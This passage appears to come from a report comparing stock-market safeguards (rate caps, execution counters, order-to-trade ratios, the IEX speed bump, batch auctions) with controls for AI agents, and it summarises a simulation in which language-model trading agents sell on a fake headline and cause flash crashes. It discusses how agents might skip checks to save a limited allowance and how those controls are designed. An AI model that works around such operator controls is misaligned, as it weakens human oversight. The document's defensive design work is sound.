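Here B is the size of the bucket and r is the number of tokens added per second. Suppose B is 50 and r is 10. A program that has been idle can send 50 messages at once, which helps when news breaks and it has to update many orders. If it then tries to send 100 a second for a minute, only 650 of its 6,000 messages get through. A counter that resets every second is less strict about bursts, since a member with a cap of 50 could send 50 messages just before the reset and 50 just after it.

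In May 2021, Citigroup's router generated 1,066,493 duplicate orders in about half an hour. The same token bucket would have let through about 17,800 of them, a reduction of 98%, but more would have followed until somebody stopped the router.

A cap must also leave room for a firm's normal business. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second during its failure, but these were spread over 154 stocks, so each stock saw only about ten a second. Knight handled about a tenth of all US share trading, so a cap on the whole firm would have had to be high and might not have stopped the faulty orders.

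### A counter that only a person can reset

RTS 6, the EU regulation on trading firms, adds a check based on how many times a trading strategy has run, regardless of speed. Its chapter *Resilience of trading systems* requires a firm to keep this count and to set a limit on repeated executions in advance. At that limit, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

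This counter can catch a slow error that a rate cap would miss. A program that repeats a mistaken purchase once a minute will never exceed a limit of ten orders a second, but a counter set to 20 will stop it after 20 minutes.

It would also have worked against Knight's fault. If Knight had counted executions separately for each customer order and stopped at 20, its 212 orders would have produced at most 4,240 trades instead of more than 4 million. The only information needed about each order would have been how often the router had acted on it.

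It is hard to choose how many times a strategy may run before a person must restart it. If a strategy normally runs 10,000 times a day and the limit is 100, someone has to restart it 100 times a day and will soon do so without checking for a fault. A limit of 20,000 avoids restarts on a normal day but lets a fault repeat 20,000 times. A limit for each customer order is easier to set, because the size of the order suggests how many executions it should need.

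### The order-to-trade ratio

The third check compares the orders a member sends with the trades that result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), known as RTS 9, gives the formula:

Ratio = (number of orders ÷ number of trades) − 1

A member that sends 5,000 orders and makes 100 trades has a ratio of 5,000 ÷ 100 − 1 = 49. If every order led to a trade, the ratio would be zero. The exchange also calculates the ratio by volume. If the same 5,000 orders were for a million shares in total and the trades covered 10,000, the volume ratio would be 99. A member breaks the limit if either ratio exceeds the exchange's maximum in any one stock.

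"Order" here includes cancellations, which count as one order each, and changes, which count as two because each cancels the old order and enters a new one. A quote counts as two orders because it offers both to buy and to sell, so changing it counts as four. If a market maker enters a quote, changes it 1,000 times as the price moves, and then withdraws it, that makes 2 + 4,000 + 2 = 4,004 orders. If the quote led to 40 trades, the ratio is about 99, although the market maker has done nothing unusual.

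RTS 9 doesn't count cancellations that follow the use of a kill switch, so stopping a faulty program doesn't worsen a firm's ratio. But exchanges only have to calculate the ratio at the end of each trading session, though they can choose a shorter period. By the end of the session a faulty program has already done its damage, so a limit on the ratio works mostly as a deterrent.

Regulators particularly wanted to deter spoofing, which Navinder Sarao admitted to after the flash crash, and "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods other firms' systems with orders and cancellations to hide manipulation. The ratio doesn't distinguish either practice from honest market making, which also involves many cancellations.

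### What happened when markets charged for messages

Italy and Canada began charging for heavy message traffic in April 2012. Studies of these charges are some of the best evidence on the side effects of such limits.

*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) examined a fee that the Milan stock exchange charged firms for sending too many orders per trade. Each day the exchange divided a firm's orders by its trades across about 250 stocks. Above 100 orders per trade, the firm paid one euro cent for each extra order, so a firm with 100 trades and 30,000 orders would have paid €200. The rate rose to 2 cents above 500 orders per trade and 2.5 cents above 1,000, but no firm paid more than €1,000 a day.

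The researchers compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 stocks of similar size and turnover from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, over the two months before the fee and the two months after. They subtracted the change in the foreign stocks from the change in the Italian ones to remove the effect of news that moved all European shares. News that affected only Italy would still distort the result.

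Until April 2012, the Canadian industry regulator IIROC charged only for completed trades. It then began charging about $0.00022 for every message as well. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compared trading in 248 stocks in March and April. The study adjusted for general market volatility but had no comparison group of unaffected stocks, so its design is weaker than the Italian one.

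| Measure | Milan | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Message traffic | From 30 to 200 orders per trade to 10 or fewer | Messages down about 30% |
| Spread | No significant change | Up 9% |
| Depth at the best prices | Down 20% | Average slightly higher |
| Price movement after a trade | Up about 45% | Up about 9% |

Depth, the amount that traders offer to buy or sell at a given price, fell in Milan by 30% across the five best prices and by about 40% at the best price in larger stocks. Friederich and Payne also found a fall in depth across the combined order books of all the electronic exchanges, so trading had not simply moved elsewhere.

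Liquidity probably suffered because market makers protect themselves by sending many messages. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.02 and news raises their value to $10.05. If the market maker doesn't update the offer in time, a faster trader buys at the old price and the market maker loses three cents a share. Anything that discourages updates makes such losses more likely. Market makers can respond by widening the spread, as seems to have happened in Canada, or by offering fewer shares, as in Milan.

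The charges were small. Malinova and colleagues classified 94 of 3,516 trader accounts as message-intensive, and these accounts sent about four-fifths of all messages. Each sent an average of 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. The researchers think traders cut back so much because they did not know in advance what the fee would be. In Milan, three of roughly 90 firms would have paid most of the fees. Friederich and Payne suspect those firms feared stricter rules if they didn't change their behaviour.

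The evidence on these fees is mixed. *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2017) studied the Milan exchange from 2011 to 2013 and found that the fee had no meaningful impact. *Throttling hyperactive robots*, by Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, found that after the Oslo exchange introduced a fee on high order-to-trade ratios, the ratios fell while depth, spreads and volatility stayed about the same. The paper attributes the difference from the results in Italy and Canada to the design of Oslo's fee. In 2013 the Canadian researchers reported no significant change in the spreads small investors paid, but a later version of their paper, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reported a 9% increase.

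Direct Edge, a US exchange, abandoned its own penalty after three months in 2012. According to Friederich and Payne, the exchange told the SEC that the scheme might have discouraged traders from posting orders at several prices in less active stocks.

There is strong evidence that even a small charge can cut message traffic, and reasonably good evidence that a badly designed one can reduce liquidity. None of these studies tested whether a limit prevents a crash or stops a runaway program. A high cap that only a faulty program would reach should do much less harm than a fee that changes how honest traders behave every day.

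### Rate limits for AI agents

The closest existing equivalent for AI agents is the rate limit on an application programming interface (API), the connection through which one program requests a service from another. Companies that sell access to language models limit how much each customer can use. In 2025, for example, Anthropic capped the number of requests each customer organization could make per minute and the amount of text it could send to and receive from the models. Anthropic enforced these caps with a token bucket, which refills a customer's allowance continuously up to a maximum. Customers who exceeded a limit received an error message with the time to wait before trying again. Anthropic also capped each organization's monthly spending.

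These limits protect the provider's computers and the customer's budget, but they restrict only use of the model, not what the agent does with the output. An agent can use one request to write a short program that sends 10,000 e-mails without any further requests to the model.

A counter that only a person can reset should also work well for AI agents. Software around an agent could stop it after 20 attempts at the same step until a named member of staff resets the counter. An agent may word each attempt differently, so the software should count attempts by type of action, such as restarting a particular server, not by identical commands.

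The market evidence also suggests that operators should choose carefully which actions count toward an AI agent's limit. Market makers who had to pay for each message updated their prices less often. If every action counts, an agent trying to save its allowance may skip useful checks, such as rereading a file before changing it. None of these studies tested AI agents, but an operator can easily avoid the problem by counting only actions that change something. The operator should also exempt actions that undo a mistake or call for help, as RTS 9 exempts cancellations after a kill switch.

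### Whose messages to count

A cap on each agent fails if one person or company can run many of them. Suppose an online shop lets each account reserve ten concert tickets an hour, and someone runs 500 agents, each with its own account. Together they can reserve 5,000 tickets an hour without any account breaking the rule. The shop needs to know who owns the accounts and apply the limit to the owner's total.

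Stock exchanges can do this because they know their members. A firm must pass the exchange's checks before it can connect, and everyone else must trade through a member. An AI agent can often open an account with only an e-mail address. Even if one service identifies the owner, it can't count what the same owner's agents do on other services unless the services share that identity.

Counting only the owner's total causes a different problem when a software vendor runs agents for many customers through a single account. If the vendor has 1,000 customers and one customer's agent uses up the limit, the other 999 lose their service too. RTS 7 covers a similar case. A member whose clients pass their market access on to others should be able to tell the different streams of orders apart. A vendor of AI agents likewise needs a limit for each customer as well as one for the whole account.

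A flat fee per message avoids part of the counting problem, because splitting traffic among many accounts does not reduce the total bill. The proposed micro-tax on interactions between agents has this advantage, although somebody still has to collect the tax from each account.

### One action can do all the damage

A cap on the number of actions can't replace a limit on value, because it doesn't account for how serious each action is. Citigroup's $444 billion basket consisted of only 349 stock orders, few enough to pass many message caps.

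The operator of an AI agent could assign points to each type of action and limit the agent to, say, 100 points an hour. Reading a file might use no points, e-mailing a customer one point, and making a payment one point for every $10. The agent could then send 100 e-mails or pay out $1,000 in an hour, but not both. Deleting a database would need a person's approval however many points were left.

Such weights work for payments, where the amount is known beforehand, but the same type of action can be harmless in one case and disastrous in another. Changing one line in a settings file would use the same number of points whether it corrects a spelling mistake or opens a company's customer records to the public.

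## The IEX speed bump and batch auctions

Market makers send so many messages because a faster trader can profit from any quote they are slow to update. IEX, a US stock exchange, tackles this problem by sending every order through a coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Three economists have proposed a bigger change, frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges would process orders in batches instead of one at a time. Both ideas deal with races between computers.

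### How a coil of fibre protects an order

IEX set out to prevent latency arbitrage, in which a trader with the fastest connections learns of a price change on one exchange and trades at the old price on another before the news arrives there. Latency is the time messages take to travel and computers take to react. News of a price change takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to SEC figures cited by a federal appeals judge, Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

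The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016) describes how the speed bump works. Traders' messages enter at Secaucus, New Jersey, run through 61,625 metres (38 miles) of coiled fibre, and continue to IEX's computers in nearby Weehawken. Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil. IEX can therefore react to a price change before it receives any order sent in response to that change.

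At first, the delay protected pegged orders, which are hidden from other traders and which IEX reprices automatically as the market moves. Suppose the best bid across US exchanges is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02. A pension fund has a pegged order on IEX to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint, $10.01. Both prices then fall by two cents on the other exchanges, and the midpoint drops to $9.99. A fast trader sees the change and tries to sell to the fund at the old price. The times below are illustrative.

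| Time after the fall | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 200 microseconds | The trader's order arrives and sells the fund 1,000 shares at $10.01. | The order enters the coil. |
| 230 microseconds | IEX finishes calculating the new price, too late. | IEX lowers the fund's bid to $9.99. |
| 550 microseconds | | The order arrives. Nobody on IEX is bidding $10.01, so it does not trade. |

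Without the coil, the fund overpays by $20 because IEX is 30 microseconds too slow. The coil allows IEX to be slower than the fastest trader, as long as it is less than 350 microseconds behind.

The coil alone does not protect an ordinary displayed order. IEX can't change a fixed price without the owner's instructions, which must also pass through the coil. If someone is offering shares at $10.00 when other exchanges move to $10.01, the coil delays both the seller's cancellation and a fast trader's buy order by 350 microseconds, so whichever entered first still arrives first.

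IEX also delays the confirmations and market data it sends to traders, so someone who buys on IEX can place orders on other exchanges before sellers there learn of the purchase and raise their prices.

### The SEC's approval and the objections

The SEC approved IEX's application to become an exchange on 17 June 2016, after receiving 474 comments. The main legal difficulty was the Order Protection Rule, which generally bars US venues from trading at a worse price than the best automated quote on another exchange. To count as automated, a quote must be available immediately. The trading company Citadel (2016) objected that the SEC was about to allow intentional delays to such quotes for the first time. The SEC (2016) decided that "immediate" allowed a delay too small to matter, and its staff set the limit at one millisecond. In its order on IEX, the SEC compared the coil to moving an exchange's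 computers farther from its nearest user by the length of the coil.

Rival exchanges and trading firms also argued that protecting only hidden orders would encourage traders to hide more of their orders, leaving others with less information about prices. Displayed orders had accounted for only 8.76% of the volume IEX matched while it was a private trading venue. The SEC replied that any IEX user could place a pegged order, and that displayed orders would trade before hidden ones at the same price.

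Another objection was that the coil can hurt ordinary investors. In the example, an investor whose sell order is already in the coil when the price falls receives $9.99 instead of $10.01, and the fund gains what she loses. The case for the coil therefore depends on whether most of the orders it affects come from fast traders who already know the price has changed.

IEX had to change its original plan for the service that forwards orders to other exchanges. Under that plan, the forwarded orders did not have to pass back through the coil, and competing brokers complained that this gave IEX's service a head start. IEX added a second 350-microsecond delay between the service and its order book, so that the service would reach the book no faster than an outside broker.

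### D-Limit and the court's ruling

To protect displayed orders as well, IEX needed the SEC's permission to reprice them. In 2019 it proposed the Discretionary Limit order, or D-Limit, which the SEC approved in 2020. IEX applies a published formula, the "crumbling quote indicator", to quotes from other exchanges to predict when the best price is about to change. When the indicator predicts a fall, it turns on for two milliseconds, and IEX usually lowers D-Limit bids by a cent while orders from fast traders are still in the coil.

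Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader, challenged the approval in court. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in July 2022 in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The main evidence was that the indicator was on for an average of 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds for each stock, yet 24% of IEX's displayed liquidity traded in those moments. Walker (2022), who wrote the opinion, reasoned that traders could hit such short windows so often only with extraordinary luck or technology.

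Citadel argued that some trading would cluster when the indicator is on even without arbitrage, because an investor who buys from every exchange at once moves prices and can turn the indicator on. The SEC answered that such investors usually send their IEX orders slightly early so that all their orders arrive together. That is plausible for professional brokers, but the 24% figure doesn't separate the two kinds of trade. The court only had to decide whether the SEC's conclusion was reasonable, so its ruling is weak evidence that D-Limit lowers investors' costs.

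The court also agreed that a 350-microsecond delay still counts as immediate. Walker compared the delay to a child blinking once before she starts cleaning her room, after being told to do it immediately, and estimated it at about an eleventh of a blink. That estimate is too high, since a blink lasts at least a tenth of a second, almost 300 times as long as the delay.

### Delays that slow only some traders

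IEX's coil imposes a symmetric delay, slowing every user's messages equally. An asymmetric delay slows orders that would trade against existing quotes but lets traders update those quotes without waiting. Cboe, another US exchange company, proposed a four-millisecond asymmetric delay for its EDGA exchange, and the SEC rejected it in February 2020.

An asymmetric delay protects every displayed quote without requiring the exchange to predict prices with a formula. If market makers lose less to faster traders, they can afford to offer better prices or more shares. But for four milliseconds after an investor sends an order, a market maker can watch prices elsewhere and withdraw a quote that has become unprofitable, which makes the best displayed price less dependable. The SEC also noted that Cboe had provided no evidence of latency arbitrage on EDGA.

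A symmetric delay gives no trader a head start over another, but it protects displayed orders only if the exchange reprices them. IEX does this with a formula that can wrongly predict a fall in price. IEX then lowers a buyer's bid, and the buyer may miss a trade at a price they were willing to pay.

Citadel argued that IEX's system was asymmetric in practice because it protects traders who post quotes from those who want to trade against them. The argument became harder to dismiss when IEX moved into options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. On IEX Options, which the SEC approved in September 2025, everyone's orders pass through the coil, but only market makers can have IEX cancel or reprice their quotes.

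One reason to favour market makers is that a single stock can have hundreds or thousands of options, and they may have to update their quotes for all of them when the stock's price changes. Market makers provide more than 99% of the orders and quotes in options markets. But IEX steps in only when a price change would hurt the market maker, not the trader on the other side. Citadel's lawyer told the court that the rule favoured one sophisticated group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel has an interest in the outcome because it accounts for about 30% of US trading in options on shares.

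A second appeals court upheld the SEC's approval in May 2026. Judge Rosenbaum wrote that IEX uses a published formula, that it reprices quotes whether or not an order is on the way, and that better quotes would benefit other investors too. The evidence was thinner than for D-Limit. Five market makers had written that latency arbitrage was costly, and one said it had driven the firm out of the business. IEX had no trading data from its options exchange, which had not opened. *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, on the legal blog *Notice & Comment*, summarised the decision as deference to the SEC on both the problem and the solution. Market makers will keep the benefit unless they respond with better prices, which would share it with investors.

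### Why a tiny lead is worth so much

An exchange with a speed bump still processes messages one at a time, so a tiny lead can decide who gets the trade. When ten firms react to the same public news at almost the same time, only one can be first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this is a flaw in market design that faster technology can't fix.

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" examines the E-mini futures contract and the SPY fund, which both track the S&P 500. Over an hour, the two prices move together almost perfectly. Over a single millisecond, their movements are almost unrelated, because one price changes slightly before the other. A fast enough trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit on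 each contract barely changed. Competition had made firms faster without reducing the reward for being first, which the paper estimates at about $75 million a year for this pair alone. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Market makers lose money in this race even if they are as fast as everyone else. Suppose one of ten equally fast firms is a market maker offering 1,000 shares at $10.00, and news raises their value to $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while the other nine try to buy. If each message is equally likely to arrive first, the market maker loses $50 nine times in ten, an average loss of $45 per race. It has to widen its spread to cover that loss, so investors pay more to trade.

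### Clearing orders together

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. An order gets no priority for arriving earlier in the interval.

In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If it didn't, the other nine firms would have to outbid one another for the 1,000 shares. A bid of $10.01 would lose to one of $10.02, and so on up to about $10.05. The market maker would sell at roughly what the shares were worth, and the fast firms would earn almost nothing from being first.

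Speed still matters when news arrives so late in the interval that the fast firm can react before the auction and a slower one can't. If the fast firm's lead is δ and the interval is τ, the share of news that arrives in that window is

δ ÷ τ

When batch auctions run every 100 milliseconds, a trader's 0.1-millisecond lead over rivals helps only 0.1% of the time, whereas it could help every time under continuous trading.

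Batching also has drawbacks. A person wouldn't notice a wait of a tenth of a second, but a program that buys one security and sells a related one at the same moment has to take a risk while it waits for the auction. If only one exchange switches to batching, prices on the others keep moving between its auctions, so its traders may learn that the market has moved before their auction takes place.

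### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, so it is hard to tell whether there was a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using the London Stock Exchange's message records from 2015, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel.

For shares in the FTSE 100 index of large UK companies, they found about one race a minute in each stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, far less than the IEX delay, and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms were responsible for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but together the races cost about 50 pence for every £10,000 traded. The researchers estimated that eliminating them would cut the cost of trading against existing quotes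 by 17%.

The researchers extended these results to stock markets worldwide and estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake. The 2026 court opinion cites a figure of this size as an annual loss to investors and credits it to the UK's FCA, which had published an earlier version of the study. Calling it a loss to investors is too strong, since some of the losses fall on the trading firms that post quotes. The worldwide total also depends on other markets resembling London's. The London results are much firmer because the researchers observed the races directly.

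### What became of batch auctions

No major stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange did the reverse in March 2020, switching from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. In Europe, Cboe runs auctions that last up to a tenth of a second alongside continuous trading. Trading in these auctions grew after the EU set limits in 2018 on trading at venues that hide orders, so some traders may have used the auctions mainly as a substitute for those venues. The SEC approved similar auctions on one of Cboe's US exchanges in 2021.

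*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) argues that exchanges have little reason to end the speed race, because they sell the fast connections and data that traders need to compete in it. IEX's record fits this argument only loosely. IEX has attracted about 3% of US share trading, which shows that some investors want protection but has not been enough to make larger exchanges copy it.

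### Time for a machine and time for a person

A delay of 350 microseconds puts slower trading machines on more equal terms with faster ones. A person couldn't read a word in that time, or in the tenth of a second between batch auctions. A delay for human review of an AI agent's actions has to last minutes or hours, and it works only when there are few actions to review.

A long delay can also help even if nobody reviews each action, as long as someone can withdraw the action in the meantime. Suppose an agent clears out a shared drive, and the software keeps the deleted files for 30 days. An employee who notices a file is missing can restore it, so the people who know the files best do the checking. Software can't withdraw an e-mail after sending it, so it has to hold the message first.

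The operator should make this delay asymmetric. If an agent's payments wait in a queue for an hour, an instruction to stop one must bypass the queue. IEX's coil delays cancellations as well as incoming orders, so on its own it can't help a trader cancel a displayed order before someone else trades against it. The objection to Cboe's proposal was that it let one side back out of a trade it had offered. That objection doesn't apply when a company is only stopping its own agent, but it would apply if the agent could offer a supplier a contract and then spend an hour looking for a better one before committing.

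Batching could help where agents compete for something scarce on a first-come, first-served basis. Suppose a clinic releases 40 appointments at noon and hundreds of patients have agents trying to book them. An agent that pauses to ask its user whether Tuesday works may lose the appointment to one that doesn't ask, so users have a reason to turn off the approval step. If the clinic instead collected requests until 6 pm and allocated the appointments by medical need, users would have hours to think, and their agents could wait for an answer without reducing their chances of getting an appointment.

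The same approach could work for concert tickets or a company's shared computing time, although no study of market auctions has tested it on AI agents. Without a measure of need, the organiser could draw lots, as long as nobody can enter through several accounts. Batching is a poor fit for work where speed matters, such as blocking a stolen credit card.

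## Language-model traders in a simulated flash crash

Some AI agents trade shares with their users' money. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review), Wang and Saxena (2026) cite more than 100,000 such agents at the US broker Robinhood. They also simulate a market in which hundreds of agents hold the same stock. In the simulation, one false headline caused a flash crash. A simplified version of LULD, the US price band and pause, did not prevent the crash, but an automatic freeze on the agents' orders did.

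None of the 15 academic papers on trading-agent designs reviewed before the simulation described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer. Seven of the designs came with published code, none of which enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk-control agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. All seven are research prototypes with no code for sending orders, so the missing limits would matter once somebody connected one to a brokerage account.

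The language-model traders are slow by market standards. Even in its fastest configuration, TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. A person could review one such decision, but not those of several hundred agents that all decide to sell within the same four minutes.

### What three models did with one headline

Wang and Saxena tested how agents might decide by giving 108 descriptions of a market to OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each description gave the recent share prices of one of three large US companies and the profit or loss on a holding of 300 shares. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold.

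The descriptions combined nine recent price changes, from −6% to +6%, with three stocks and two holdings, one just bought and one already down 3%. Each combination appeared once without news and once with an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, for a total of 108 descriptions. Each model responded to each one three times.

| Model | With the headline | Without the headline |
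|---|---|---|
| Luna | Sold in 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek | Sold in every case | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was already losing money |
| Gemini | Sold in every case | Often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money |

When a model sold in response to the headline, it sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna and DeepSeek also usually sold when the news was a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

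Wang and Saxena then tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time they were given a copy of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. But when Luna was given the false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 or the fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, it held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

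Gemini's answers to the Associated Press tweet show how such a test can mislead. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet had its original wording, which named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the researchers replaced the name with "the President". Gemini had apparently recognized a famous hoax from its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax.

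### A market with one stock

The simulated market has one stock, worth exactly $100, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. In each step,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is how much buying or selling one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and rises as much as fivefold when the price is volatile, to imitate falling liquidity. The simulation also includes "value traders", who know the stock is worth $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that and sell at the same rate when it is above.

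Steady selling therefore lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. Someone who sells 200 shares a second pushes the price down by about 200 ÷ 80 = $2.50. This explains the size of two of the three shocks that Wang and Saxena tested:

- A fake headline reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15. Without agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
- A sell program sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second. Without agents, the price falls by 2.6%.
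- An outside crash begins when a larger program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. Without agents, the price falls by 9.2%, about as far as the Dow fell on 6 May 2010.

Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time that Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents' decisions are staggered. At each decision, an agent buys or sells with the probabilities from the earlier test instead of calling a language model. The researchers ran each setting 50 times with different random noise and counted any fall to at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash.

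### From a headline to a crash

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. Every run with 300 or more agents had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents behaved like.

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at about $100 for four minutes, until the first orders arrived. It then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In runs like this one, the agents sold 63% of their users' shares at prices at least 5% below value. Someone who sold the stock short before posting the headline could have profited from those sales without hacking any of the agents.

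Two hundred agents together own only 60,000 shares, half as many as the sell program sells without causing a crash. If nearly all of them sell within four minutes, they sell about 233 shares a second, which should lower the price by only about 3% according to the formula. But each agent sells its 300 shares in one order, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents once liquidity has thinned. A few of these orders in quick succession can therefore push the price down several dollars before the value traders catch up.

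Two of Wang and Saxena's variations support this explanation. In one, liquidity did not thin. In the other, each agent split its sale into four orders spread over time. With 200 agents, the headline never caused a crash in either variation, but with 400 agents, every run crashed in both.

DeepSeek agents sold once their holdings were losing money, so even without false news, 300 of them turned the harmless 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs. In the outside crash, 400 of them deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents had no effect on either shock because they never sold on price alone.

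Faster agents made the externally triggered crash worse. When the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell by 35.9%. The slow agents' orders arrived near the end of the five-minute sell program, while the fast agents sold during it and then had time to react to the lower price they had helped cause. Speeding up the model would not make these agents safer, even though each would respond sooner.

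### Why the price band missed the headline crash

Wang and Saxena added limit up-limit down (LULD) rules to the market, with the 5% band, 15-second wait and five-minute pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. The headline did not trigger a pause in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, but the price still fell by 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

The band failed because the average fell along with the price, as it does in any steady decline. Suppose a stock falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, so the lower band has moved from $95 to $91.96, just below the price. The price never touches the band during the fall. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, slowly enough for the band to stay below the price.

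The real rule might do somewhat better or worse than the simplified one. Its reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%, so the real band lags further behind a falling price. In the example, the price would reach the band after about three minutes, at around $94. But the real average is taken over trades instead of seconds, so a burst of trades at low prices pulls it down faster. The simulation shows that a crash caused by slow agents can avoid the band, but the finding of zero pauses in 300 runs applies only to the simplified rule.

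LULD triggered an average of two pauses per run in the outside crash and limited the fall to 12.9% instead of 17.3%. It did not remove the agents' effect, because their orders were held during each pause and executed afterwards. A real pause could work better if the agents used the time to reconsider and cancel their orders.

### Freezing orders and halting agents

The researchers also tested three checks that act on the agents instead of the whole market:

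- The order freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast within a minute. The trigger is three times the standard deviation of price changes in a calm minute. The freeze does not wait for an answer from a language model.
- Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and halt an agent that has lost more than 3% of the value of a full position. They use the broker's prices, which a false headline cannot alter.
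- Corroboration prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents, except in the first row.

| Check | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no check | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
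| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze, hard limits and corroboration | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze works well partly because it stops only the agents, so the value traders can keep buying. A market-wide pause stops buyers as well as sellers. Like Stop Logic, the freeze also works without anyone knowing what caused the fall.

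Hard limits work better when a fall in price starts the selling than when the headline does. An agent that has already lost 3% can't add its own sales to the fall, but agents reacting to the headline sell before they have lost anything. Even with the limits, the market crashed in 6% of the headline runs with 400 agents.

Corroboration completely stopped the crash set off by a headline but had no effect when the agents reacted to prices. It also has to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the first, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking only who published the news would probably not have stopped the four historical hoaxes, which came from a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

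In these tests, every agent had the same freeze. Agents in a real market use different brokers and software, so they would all have the same freeze only if a rule required it.

### Why a stop-loss made the crash worse

Wang and Saxena also tested a version of the 3% loss limit that sold an agent's shares instead of halting the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, covering all three models and all three shocks, the price fell by more than half.

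The stop-losses triggered one another, in the same kind of chain that Stop Logic is meant to detect among stop orders. The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares. If they all sold in the same second, the formula would lower the price by $48 even before liquidity thinned.

Even with the order freeze, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze. An operator who gives an agent an emergency action therefore has to decide whether the other checks also apply to that action.

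A fall of more than half is partly an artefact of the formula, since a real exchange's price bands would block trades so far from the recent price. The direction of the result is more reliable, because a halted agent adds no selling, while a stop-loss adds selling when there are already too few buyers.

A stop-loss can still make sense for one investor. If a company is going bankrupt, selling after a 3% loss is much better than keeping the shares. But the simulated stock was worth $100 throughout these runs, so every sale far below that price was a mistake. The experiment shows the danger of giving hundreds of agents the same stop-loss on the same stock, but not when a single investor should sell.

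AI agents outside markets can have the same problem. Suppose 400 agents use one database, and each has a safety rule that moves its work to a backup server when the database slows down. If they all move at once, they may overload the backup too. A rule that made them wait would add no load, but it would delay their work.

### The cost of a sensitive trigger

A price fall of three standard deviations triggers the freeze. Given the noise in this market, that is less than 24 cents, or about a quarter of 1%. Under the price formula, one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, so two agents making such sales within a few seconds can trigger the freeze.

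In an hour without any shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered the freeze 0.6 times on average, while Gemini agents, which traded more, triggered it 2.4 times. Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, Gemini agents could not place new orders for about 24 minutes of a calm hour. Raising the trigger to five standard deviations cut false freezes to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the hard limits, this looser freeze still kept the deepest fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

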